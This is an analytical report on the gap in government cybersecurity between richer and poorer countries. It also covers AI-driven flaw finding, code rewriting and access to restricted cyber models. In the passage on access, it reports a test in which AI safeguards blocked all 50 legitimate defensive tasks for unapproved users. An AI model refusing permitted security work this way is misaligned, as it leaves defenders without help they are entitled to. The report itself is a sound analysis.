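Money does not explain all of the results. About 52% of domains in both the richest and the poorest countries supported TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, compared with 42% in upper-middle-income countries. The software is free, and Silva and colleagues conclude that upgrading depends more on how well a government is run than on what it can spend. However, the security certificates that prove a website is genuine had expired more often in low-income countries. A new server often comes with modern encryption, but somebody has to keep renewing certificates and installing patches.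 The poorest countries may therefore be worse at maintaining systems than at setting them up.

Maintenance was slow elsewhere too. Of the 20 most serious and widespread vulnerabilities that Silva and colleagues found, half had been publicly known for more than a year.

The true gap may be smaller than the scan suggests. Software distributors often fix a flaw in an old version without changing the version number, so a patched server can look vulnerable. Other servers hide their version and look safe. If rich governments hide versions more often, their servers will seem better maintained than they are. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because four in five rich-country servers would have to hide their versions while every low-income server showed them.

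The scan also covers only what outsiders can see. The ministry's benefits portal could have passed it with an up-to-date web server in front of a database that nobody has supported since 2022. The scan is almost four years old, so it can't show whether AI has led any government to patch faster.

### Counting reported breaches

*Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book by Vergara Cobos (2024), counts incidents instead of flaws, combining two databases. The University of Maryland's database has more than 14,000 incidents from 2014 to early 2024, mostly from specialist websites. World Bank researchers built the other from 5 million news articles in 98 languages. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant stories, it had about 30,000 incidents in 179 countries between 2017 and 2022.

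About 70% of the disclosed incidents were in high-income countries, which had 1.16 billion internet users in 2023. All other countries, which the book calls developing, had 4.25 billion. High-income countries therefore had eight or nine times as many disclosed incidents per internet user as developing countries.

Some of this difference comes from reporting. Banks in many rich countries must disclose breaches by law, while many developing countries have no such rule for private companies. The Maryland database also relies on English-language websites and covers only a third of the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024) found that rich countries' share of incidents was 76% in the Maryland data and still 70% in data collected by searching in more languages.

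The book estimates that more than 40% of incidents go unreported. If exactly 40% did, all of them in developing countries, rich countries would still have more than twice as many incidents per internet user. The rates would be equal only if about 70% of all incidents went unreported, all of them in developing countries. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out because unreported incidents can't be counted.

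A more likely explanation is that poorer countries have less to attack. In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 63% elsewhere. A registry that keeps its land records on paper can't lose them to ransomware. A better measure would be breaches per thousand benefits portals or hospital record systems, but that would require a worldwide count of those systems.

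This protection weakens as governments put more services online. From 2014 to 2023, disclosed incidents grew fastest in upper-middle-income countries, by an average of 37% a year.

### What the Global Cybersecurity Index measures

The best-known comparison of countries is the Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. It scores each country out of 100, with up to 20 points each for laws, technical measures, organisation, capacity building and cooperation. The current edition is *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024). The figures below come from the World Bank book.

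| Income group | Median score in 2024 | Average gain since 2020 | Yearly growth in disclosed incidents, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 45 | 24 points | No figure |
| Lower-middle | 63 | 17 points | 17% |
| Upper-middle | 66 | 13 points | 37% |
| High | 94 | 4 points | 22% |

The gap in scores is large but closing, though it is less clear how well the scores reflect safety. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* describes the index as an assessment of countries' "commitment", and each government nominates an official to collect its data. A government can gain points by passing a law or publishing a strategy while its ministries still use unsupported databases. According to Vergara Cobos, developing countries do best on laws and worst on capacity building.

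Ecuador's score rose by more than 60 points between 2020 and 2024. In 2023, an attack on its electoral system kept most overseas voters from voting online. A country can change its laws much faster than its computer systems, though Ecuador's reforms may have prevented other attacks.

Technical measures include having a national incident response team. *Cybersecurity*, a summary of the index by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, reports that 139 countries had an active team, over 30% more than in 2021. More than 50 countries had no active team. The count doesn't distinguish a three-person team that works office hours from one that can help several ministries at once.

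A low score on the index may still be a useful warning. Between 2014 and 2023, disclosed incidents roughly tripled in countries that started with low scores and doubled in those that started with high scores. Better preparation in the high-scoring countries could explain the difference, but so could faster digitisation in the low-scoring ones.

Vergara Cobos also compares the index with a separate exposure score built from 23 variables, such as internet speed, wealth and political stability. The comparison suggests that some middle-income countries face the highest relative risk, because they have enough online to attract attackers but weaker protection than rich countries. This is plausible and consistent with attacks becoming cheaper. However, the exposure score includes the number of disclosed incidents, so a country that reports its breaches looks more exposed than one that hides them.

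### Money and staff

Governments in the United States and Canada spend more than $30 per person on cybersecurity, according to the World Bank book, while those in India and Mexico spend less than $1. Income per person is about thirty times higher in the United States than in India, so the two countries spend roughly the same share of income. But American income is about six times Mexico's, so Mexico spends a much smaller share than the United States does.

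Comparable counts of security staff are scarce. The book cites an industry estimate of more than 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide in 2023 and says that developing countries, small companies and civilian government agencies suffer most from the shortage.

Rich governments have trouble hiring too. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that several departments had more than half of their cybersecurity team posts vacant in 2023–24. The same office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that one in three cybersecurity posts across government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. British departments could raise their pay, but a poor country may have no trained people to hire at any salary it can afford.

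### Old systems in rich countries

Governments that bought computers early now maintain the oldest ones. British departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the National Audit Office found that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* reports that officials had rated 28% of them, or about 64, red, meaning that problems were likely and would have a high impact. Separately, independent assessors found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical systems in 2024.

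In the United States, the legacy systems that GAO lists as most in need of modernisation are between 23 and 59 years old, according to FedManager's *GAO: Agencies Slow to Replace Outdated Tech*. One belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency and runs on obsolete hardware with known vulnerabilities. MeriTalk quotes GAO as saying that the agency can't correct them without modernising the system. Money for patches would therefore not fix them.

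The British and American figures can't be compared because Britain's 228 is a minimum count of all the legacy systems in its departments, while GAO picked 11 urgent cases from a much larger number. Neither figure shows that rich countries have more legacy systems than poor ones. Britain has a figure because its departments counted their legacy systems, and a government that has never done so can't report a total.

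Poorer countries' systems are probably newer on average, because most of their digital services are recent. Only about 7% of people in developing countries used the internet in 2005. But new systems can become legacy ones quickly, as the ministry's portal did eight years after it opened. Rich countries may have well-kept websites in front of very old systems, while poorer countries have newer systems that fewer people maintain. Both can be easy to breach, but they need different repairs.

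### How much a breach hurts

The expected loss from breaches combines the chance of a breach with the harm it does:

expected yearly loss as a share of income = chance of a breach in a year × loss from a breach ÷ national income

The following example uses invented countries with the same chance of a serious breach.

| Country | National income | Chance of a breach | Loss from a breach | Loss as a share of income | Expected yearly loss |
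|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $1 trillion | 4% | $500 million | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Poor | $20 billion | 4% | $200 million | 1% | 0.04% |

The poor country loses less money in the breach, but its loss is twenty times as large relative to its income. For the two countries' expected losses to be equal relative to income, the poor country would have to suffer breaches one-twentieth as often.

The usual real example is Costa Rica, where the 2022 attacks cost about 2.4% of yearly GDP, according to the World Bank book. By comparison, the attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner $2.457 billion in nine months, less than 0.01% of American GDP.

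However, the Costa Rican figure is weak. It comes from a university teaching case and amounts to losses of $30 million a day for 56 days. Businesses probably lost less per day as they adapted, and some delayed shipments would have gone out later. If the daily loss had halved after two weeks, the total would be about 1.5% of GDP. The comparison with Change Healthcare is also uneven, because it sets an economy-wide estimate against one company's costs. Even so, if the Costa Rican figure were ten times too high and the Change Healthcare figure ten times too low, Costa Rica's loss would still be larger as a share of GDP.

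To look for harm to growth, Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared changes in disclosed incidents with changes in GDP per person, allowing for population and internet use. In the Maryland data, a doubling of incidents in developing countries was associated with about 1% lower GDP per person. They found no statistically significant link in rich countries. The link in developing countries was not significant either when they used the larger multilingual database, so the 1% result may be due to chance. They call the results correlations, not proof. A political crisis, for example, could both damage an economy and provoke more attacks.

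The World Bank book draws a stronger conclusion from this research. It says a developing country that cut its major incidents over a decade from about 50 to 7 could raise GDP per person by around 1.5%. Vergara Cobos later estimated, in an interview with Daly (2025), that rising exposure to incidents costs countries 0.2% to 0.6% of income per person a year. That would be $10 to $30 per person in a country with an average income of $5,000.

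*Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness?* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav, 2026), the newest World Bank study, compares growth in five sectors across 178 countries. Better preparation was associated with growth about 1 to 2 percentage points a year higher in sectors vulnerable to cyberattack than in less exposed sectors. The effect was slightly larger in rich countries than in poorer ones, perhaps because rich countries are better at putting their laws and plans into practice.

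Comparing losses with national income can also hide serious harm to one institution. The HSE later estimated that the Irish attack cost €102 million, which was less than 0.5% of its yearly budget but about half its yearly IT spending. A finance ministry might barely notice such a bill, but the IT department would have to cancel other repairs to pay it unless it got more money.

Low digitisation can reduce both the chance of a breach and the harm it does. Costa Rican customs officials could still go back to paper, whereas Albania had already closed its in-person counters. If a poor country moves all its services online and drops its paper procedures, each breach can do more harm, even if its servers are no easier to attack.

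### Differences within a country

Sectors in the same country also differ, but the results are less consistent. *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me* (2018) checked 75,000 popular websites for vulnerable versions of the ready-made code that runs in visitors' browsers. Financial sites were the worst, at 52% vulnerable, followed by government sites at 50%. The average was 38% overall and 21% among the 100 most popular sites. The evidence is old, and a flaw in a bank's web pages does not necessarily give anyone access to its payment systems. Still, the results show that a large security budget doesn't guarantee well-maintained software.

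Reported incidents give a better picture of banks. Finance ranked sixth among sectors for disclosed incidents in rich countries and third in developing ones. Vergara Cobos attributes its lower rank in rich countries to strong regulators and a competitive market for security services. Government had the most disclosed incidents in developing countries, with about 36%, while health care had the most in rich countries, with 16%. Government's share in developing countries is probably inflated, because many companies there don't have to disclose their breaches.

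Suppliers can create the same weakness in many institutions, including in rich countries. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) looked for a flaw that let strangers send email in an organisation's name. In Belgium, the researchers found it in at least 45 of 581 municipalities, three of the ten provinces and at least eight federal services, all of which relied on local hosting companies. In the Netherlands, vulnerable ministries typically let about 25 outside parties send email for them. The researchers confirmed that one of those parties was vulnerable, so a ministry could be exposed even if it maintained its own systems well.

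Small organisations also seem to be falling behind large ones. The World Bank book cites IBM figures showing that the average cost of a data breach rose 13.4% between 2022 and 2023 for organisations with fewer than 500 employees, but fell 2.5% for those with more than 25,000. These figures are per breach, so they don't show that small organisations suffered more breaches.

The data indicate that public servers are less well maintained in poorer countries, and that a breach there probably does more harm relative to income. They do not show that poorer countries have been breached more often. If cheap AI agents now attack every vulnerable server they can find, breaches should follow the pattern of the 2023 scan more closely. Repeating that scan and recording which supplier runs each server would show whether the gap in maintenance has widened and how much of it comes from a few badly run hosts.

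## Can AI make repair as cheap as attack?

In June 2026 the British government published the results of an experiment in which nine public organisations used AI models to look for flaws in the government's published code. According to the government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, they made 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on AI usage, which works out to about £32 per finding.

The £13,000 covers only the AI usage. Specialists also met every week, built their own tools around the models and checked the important results by hand. If two people from each organisation gave one day a week for four weeks, at an illustrative £500 a day, their time cost £36,000, not counting repairs.

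Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses the teams already knew about and had contained in other ways, so fewer than 407 were new. The government says departments fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. It doesn't say how many were critical, or how many of the others departments fixed. The government concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", and each finding still had to go through the normal patching process.

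The teams could start quickly because the code was already public and needed little extra review before they shared it with AI companies. The next phase will include closed code, which is more like the ministry's portal.

### Thousands of flaws and hundreds of patches

Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. It also searches open-source software for flaws itself and reports them to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Its dashboard for this open-source work showed the following totals on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

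| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as genuine | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws and one in sixty of the possible flaws. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some may be wrong.

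Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are even worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public list, 15 of them new since September. But the headline total on the dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same eight weeks. The two sets of figures already disagreed in September, when Garrity suspected in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that nobody was checking the list carefully enough.

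Even by Anthropic's higher count, the backlog is growing. Over those eight weeks, maintainers released about 26 patches a week, while the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the flaws already reported to them, even if no new reports arrived.

Some reports don't need a patch. Anthropic's list includes more than 1,600 duplicates, and maintainers had sometimes fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. The models also seem to overrate severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

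The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but a maintainer may still judge that a real bug does not endanger anyone. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes 34 reports examined by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited a decision. If each of the 25 decided reports took three hours to check, Stenberg spent about 12 hours per confirmed vulnerability. Curl is only one project, and people had already searched it thoroughly, so other projects may get better results.

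People are the bottleneck at every stage after discovery. In October Anthropic said it lacked the staff to check what its models had found, and it began offering maintainers a free scanner whose results they check themselves. But maintainers are short of time too. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

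Companies that search their own code have repaired it much faster. According to the same update, customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they could change the code themselves, without going through volunteers.

Nobody has published a full count of repairs by Glasswing's partners. The partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, and those patches do not appear on Anthropic's dashboard (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Public disclosures offer some indirect evidence of progress. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about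 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Software makers often disclose a flaw when they release its patch, so many of these probably had patches.

Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its data. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

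The open-source work can still help countries that are not part of Glasswing. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list was in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect health data. But a ministry benefits only if someone installs the corrected version on its server.

### Rewriting old software

Rewriting a program can remove a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch usually removes only one. Programs written in older languages such as C can read or change memory they should not touch, and attackers often exploit these errors to take over machines. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests using the company's models to rebuild legacy code in such languages.

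The cost of rewriting large software systems has fallen sharply. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000.

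GitHub therefore paid about 15 cents per line for AI. If the ministry's portal has 200,000 lines, rewriting it at the same rate would take $30,000 of AI, less than the $40,000 its supplier quoted for one patch. Labour would add to the cost, but writing new code would no longer be the main obstacle.

A rewrite doesn't necessarily make a system safe. A faithful translation of the portal into Rust would copy the faulty rules in its upload page. The Hacker News cites warnings from the security companies 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, so people still need to review them.

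### Proving that software is safe

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program obeys a stated rule on every input the proof covers. It used to be far too expensive for ordinary software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Another program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

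Each proof covers only the rule somebody wrote down. A useful rule for the portal would be that no claimant can open another claimant's file. Someone could probably state that precisely, and AI might prove it or find the flaw that makes it false. Proving that the portal pays widows the right pension would be much harder, because nobody at the ministry can fully explain what the code is supposed to do.

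### What a neglected system lacks

The organisations in these examples could work on the code, test it and decide when to release a new version, but the ministry needs help to do any of these things.

| What a repair needs | The ministry's problem | How far AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The supplier keeps it | Models can study a finished program, but this one runs on the supplier's servers |
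| Tests | The cheapest bid left them out | Models can write tests from what the portal does now, including its mistakes |
| A legal right to change the code | The contract doesn't grant one | Not at all |
| Staff who know the system | They have left or retired | Models can explain what the code does, but often not why |
| Permission to stop the service | Claimants need their payments | Rehearsing the change on a copy can shorten the interruption |

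Suppose the ministry obtains the code and has AI rewrite it. To check the new portal, it runs 100,000 past claims through both versions, and 99.8% of the payments match. The other 200 could be errors in the new code, old errors that the rewrite corrected, or exceptions that the law requires but nobody documented. Someone who knows benefits law has to decide which each one is. At two hours per claim, this would take one person ten weeks, even if the rewrite took only 11 days.

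AI would not speed up a simple patch much either. If it cut the programmers' work in the earlier 155-day example to one day, the patch would still take 128 days.

An attacker doesn't need any of the things in the table. An attacker whose exploit fails on the portal can try again or move on to another target, but if a repair fails, thousands of people may not get their benefits. The ministry therefore has to be much surer that a repair will work than an attacker has to be of an exploit, and reaching that certainty mostly takes staff time. AI may make repair nearly as cheap as attack for a company like GitHub, but it can't yet do so for a ministry that doesn't control its own system.

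### Who can use the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the models that are best at finding flaws, though they have widened access since the spring.

| Month in 2026 | New access | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| April | Glasswing begins, with Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Glasswing expands | About 150 more organisations |
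| August | Claude Security starts to use Mythos 5 | Business customers, for their own code |
| October | Anthropic offers three levels of access, and free scans | Vetted security teams, and open-source projects |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber | At first, a small number of approved customers |

OpenAI set out to reach more defenders than Anthropic did. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets vetted defenders use models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* describes a more specialised model for defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, which at the time let only about 40 organisations use Mythos.

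In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, a Financial Times report named 14 of them: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight countries in western Europe. All except India are high-income countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, so the extension may have included a few other poorer countries, but it left most of them out.

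The way Anthropic chooses partners also works against small countries. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fewer than 20 countries have that many inhabitants, so a national benefits portal would rarely qualify. Large suppliers have a better chance, and many of the new partners are companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations, including governments, depend on. A government that buys software from one of them may benefit without applying, but the ministry's supplier is too small to qualify.

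Partners can also lose access at short notice. Red Hot Cyber reports that on 12 June Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone in Glasswing and said it was working with the US government to restore them. A hospital in another country that had built its defences around these models could have done little about the suspension.

By autumn, smaller organisations had more ways to get access to AI security tools. Since August, any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan has been able to scan its own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites security teams to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on whether they defend systems, test them by simulated attack or do more specialised work. Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme* describes a plan to offer OpenAI's tools through security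 companies' products, so those companies' customers would not need their own approval. The portal's supplier could use some of these routes if it wanted to and could pay.

The largest users are still in rich alliances. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

### Should access be restricted?

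Both companies restrict access because a model that helps organisations find flaws in their own software could also help attackers find them. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. It expected other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted the most important organisations to use that time to repair their software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly describes a limited "defender's window" before strong offensive tools become widely available.

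OpenAI argued in the spring that Anthropic was restricting such capabilities to too small a group, and called for trusted access that lets defenders move faster than attackers (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). But OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a few approved customers at first, because of concern that it could make attacks much worse in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

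Critics object to leaving this choice to companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and therefore an advantage over their competitors. HaystackID, a company that sells data and security services, wrote that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". A hospital in Kenya, for example, may face the same AI-driven attacks as one in Canada, but its supplier is less likely to have been an early partner.

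The British experiment suggests this disadvantage is smaller than it sounds. The government found that many leading and near-leading models performed about equally well at scanning code when experts divided the work into well-defined tasks. An excluded organisation could therefore find many of its flaws with an ordinary model if it had good staff, without whom it would struggle even with Mythos.

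However, safeguards on ordinary models can block legitimate security work. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 tasks in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for users without special approval, 46 for users with basic defensive approval, and none for users approved to simulate attacks. A defender who wants to test whether a flaw is dangerous may therefore need approval to simulate attacks.

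The case for tightly restricting access to Mythos was strongest in April, when few attackers had a comparable model. It has weakened since the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out in August. A national security team still waiting for access in December may have worse tools than its attackers, unless it runs an open model itself.

Sharing a model's results instead of the model itself is a sensible compromise. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a suggested patch or a security alert and can't ask the model for an exploit. This could give small suppliers in poorer countries most of the benefit of the model. It would not help the ministry directly, because the tool scans only code that the user owns.

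### Measures that need no new code

The ministry can make the portal safer without changing its code. In its May update, Anthropic recommended stricter default settings, two-factor authentication and complete logs, because these help even when a patch comes late. These measures matter even more for the portal's unsupported database.

| Measure | What it would do for the portal | What it would not prevent |
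|---|---|---|
| Remove parts from the internet | Only the ministry's own network could reach the staff and administrator pages | Attacks through the public claims page |
| Isolate the database | Only the portal's server could connect to it, so an intruder elsewhere could not | Theft by someone who controls that server |
| Use two-factor authentication | A stolen staff password would not be enough to log in | Exploits that bypass the login |
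| Keep an offline backup | The ministry could restore files that ransomware had encrypted or deleted | Theft of the files |
| Record and limit access | An account that opened hundreds of files would set off an alarm | Slow theft that stays under the limit |

The ministry can also limit how many files an intruder could steal. Suppose the portal holds files on 2 million people, but only 50,000 have a current claim. If technicians move the other files to a machine with no outside connection, an intruder who takes over the portal can reach only the remaining 2.5%. Officials would have to request an old file, which might take a day. For most closed claims, that delay would do little harm.

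For the offline backup, the ministry could copy the database to removable disks every night and keep two sets, one always disconnected. After an attack it would lose at most a day or two of new claims, which it could ask people to submit again. Staff should practise restoring the portal from the disks at least once a year.

Hiding source code is another cheap measure, but it achieves less. In the spring of 2026, NHS England closed many of its public code repositories because it feared that AI would find flaws in them. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI*, estimates of how many it closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850, and independent researchers had already saved copies of the code. Terence Eden, who once led the NHS's work on open technology, called the decision an overreaction by managers without technical knowledge. The UK Government's *AI, open code and vulnerability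 risk in the public sector* advises departments to keep publishing code by default if they maintain it to a minimum standard. It argues that settings, access controls and outdated components usually affect the risk more than whether outsiders can read the code.

The ministry would still need its supplier for most of these measures, because the supplier runs the servers. But a technician could do much of the work in weeks, without the source code and without understanding the pension rules. The ministry should also have somebody check the barriers regularly, since one forgotten internet connection can undo them.

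## What has outside help with cybersecurity achieved?

If the ministry can't find technicians to isolate its portal, it can ask its national government, a foreign donor or a development bank for help. Emergency help pays for incident response after a breach. Capacity building, which usually takes years, provides money, training, equipment or staff to help a country or institution defend itself. Money to replace old systems is much rarer, judging by the budgets of some large programmes.

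| Programme | Budget | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity reserve | €36 million over three years | Emergency help |
| US aid to Costa Rica's technology ministry | $25 million | Capacity building |
| US aid to Costa Rica's public security ministry | $9.8 million over three years | Capacity building |
| US aid to Albania after the 2022 attack | $50 million pledged | Recovery and capacity building |
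| US contract with IBM for Albania and other countries | $95 million | Capacity building |
| Tallinn Mechanism for Ukraine | €302.6 million since December 2023 | Equipment, training and incident response |
| US grants to state and local governments | $1 billion over four years | Capacity building |
| World Bank programme in the Philippines | $40 million | More resilient telecoms networks |

None of these programmes is mainly meant to replace old applications like the ministry's portal, and doing so would cost far more. Costa Rica has about as many people as Ireland, but the two American grants to its government total about a twentieth of the €657 million that Ireland's HSE expected to spend on repair.

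### Costa Rica after 2022

Costa Rica had very few defenders when Conti attacked. Gezer Molina, cybersecurity director at the technology ministry, MICITT, said in an interview that three people had looked after the state's cybersecurity, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays (Pacheco, 2026, *Micitt*). Molina said incidents always come at night, at weekends or on holidays. After the attacks, MICITT examined 226 public institutions and found that 188 had no specialised security staff, according to Q Costa Rica's *Most institutions in Costa Rica do not have cybersecurity personnel*. Outside companies had built systems for 28 of them without considering security.

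The United States sent Costa Rica emergency help in 2022 and announced the $25 million in March 2023. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) said the money would let Costa Rica set up a national security operations centre, where staff watch government networks and respond to attacks. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) reported that President Chaves had asked for the money and that some of it was for training, hardware and software licences. In August 2023, U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023) announced the separate $9.8 million for a second centre, at the public security ministry.

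According to MICITT's annual report, *Memoria 2025-2026*, the larger grant gave ministries and other providers of essential services security tools, technical support and specialised training. MICITT's own cybersecurity office now has 21 staff, who work around the clock, and the ministry says this helped Costa Rica end the state of emergency it declared in 2022. But in 2025, two years after the announcement, MICITT was still reviewing how much of the American money it had yet to receive.

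Other donors paid for smaller projects. South Korea trained about 25 officials in digital forensics in September 2025. In March 2026 MICITT received a first package of EU-funded equipment for its operations centre and response team, according to FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026).

The best independent evidence comes from Costa Rica's audit office, but it is too early to show whether the aid worked. The Contraloría General (2023) examined critical systems at the health ministry, which attackers had hit in September 2022. The ministry had since adopted new security rules, but the auditors still found weaknesses in its security and in its plans to keep services running. The audit came out in June 2023, three months after the White House's announcement, so it describes the problem the aid had to solve.

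Later results are mixed. MICITT handled 35 incidents in public institutions between January and late November 2026, compared with 15 in all of 2025. The increase does not show that the aid failed, because a larger team watching more networks will find more incidents, and attacks were also increasing elsewhere. Murillo (2026), in *Costa Rica entre los 10 primeros en el mundo en recibir ataques*, cites Microsoft figures showing that ransomware attacks rose 39% in a year in Costa Rica and 103% in Switzerland.

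Damage is a better measure than the number of incidents. Molina said that no attack in 2026 had paralysed an institution the way Conti's did. The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners*, an opinion article calling for more such aid, credits American support with helping a Costa Rican oil refinery to repel ransomware in late 2024. Both reports are encouraging, but they come from a recipient and from supporters of the aid, and Costa Rica may not have faced another gang as determined as Conti.

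Costa Rica's neighbours have benefited as well. MICITT shares information about threats with other governments, and Molina said this had let the Dominican Republic block attacks minutes before they arrived.

The aid has so far mostly protected national institutions, and the clearest gap is in local government. Only "very few" of the 84 municipalities are connected to MICITT's monitoring, and some have no IT staff at all. Molina compared his team to firefighters when an institution is connected, and to forensic police who arrive after the event when it is not. In one municipality, the team found signs that attackers had used automation to exploit a single vulnerability across many government systems. MICITT has not confirmed that any attacker used AI in Costa Rica, but AI makes this kind of cheap, broad attack easier.

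### Albania and its neighbours

The United States pledged $50 million to help Albania recover from the Iranian attack and strengthen its defences, according to The Cipher Brief. That is twice the main grant to Costa Rica, although Albania has about half as many people. The pledge may have been larger partly because Albania is a member of NATO and had reportedly considered asking its allies to treat the attack as an attack on all of them.

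Albania also benefited from IBM's $95 million contract with USAID, the American aid agency. Under it, IBM trained security staff and strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure in Albania, Kosovo, Moldova, Azerbaijan and other countries.

Attackers disrupted Albania's parliament in December 2023 and its statistics institute in early 2024, so the help did not stop attacks. However, these two incidents do not show that the help failed, since both were much narrower than the 2022 attack. A fair test would be to compare how long intruders stayed inside the systems and how quickly services returned, before and after the help.

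### What the American cuts ended

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $60 billion of USAID grants and contracts. The Cipher Brief reports that more than $175 million of this was for cybersecurity, spread over more than a dozen programmes. That is about 0.3% of the total. The cancelled work included the IBM contract and a long-running project to protect Ukraine's electricity grid. Some of the money had gone towards secure telecoms equipment, so the $175 million overstates how much help poorer countries lost in defending public systems.

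Costa Rica kept its grant when the US administration paused foreign assistance. Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver for it, and the money came from a State Department cybersecurity fund, not from USAID. Albania and its neighbours lost the IBM contract. Political support and the choice of agency seem to have influenced which aid continued, and there is no sign that anyone compared the programmes' results first.

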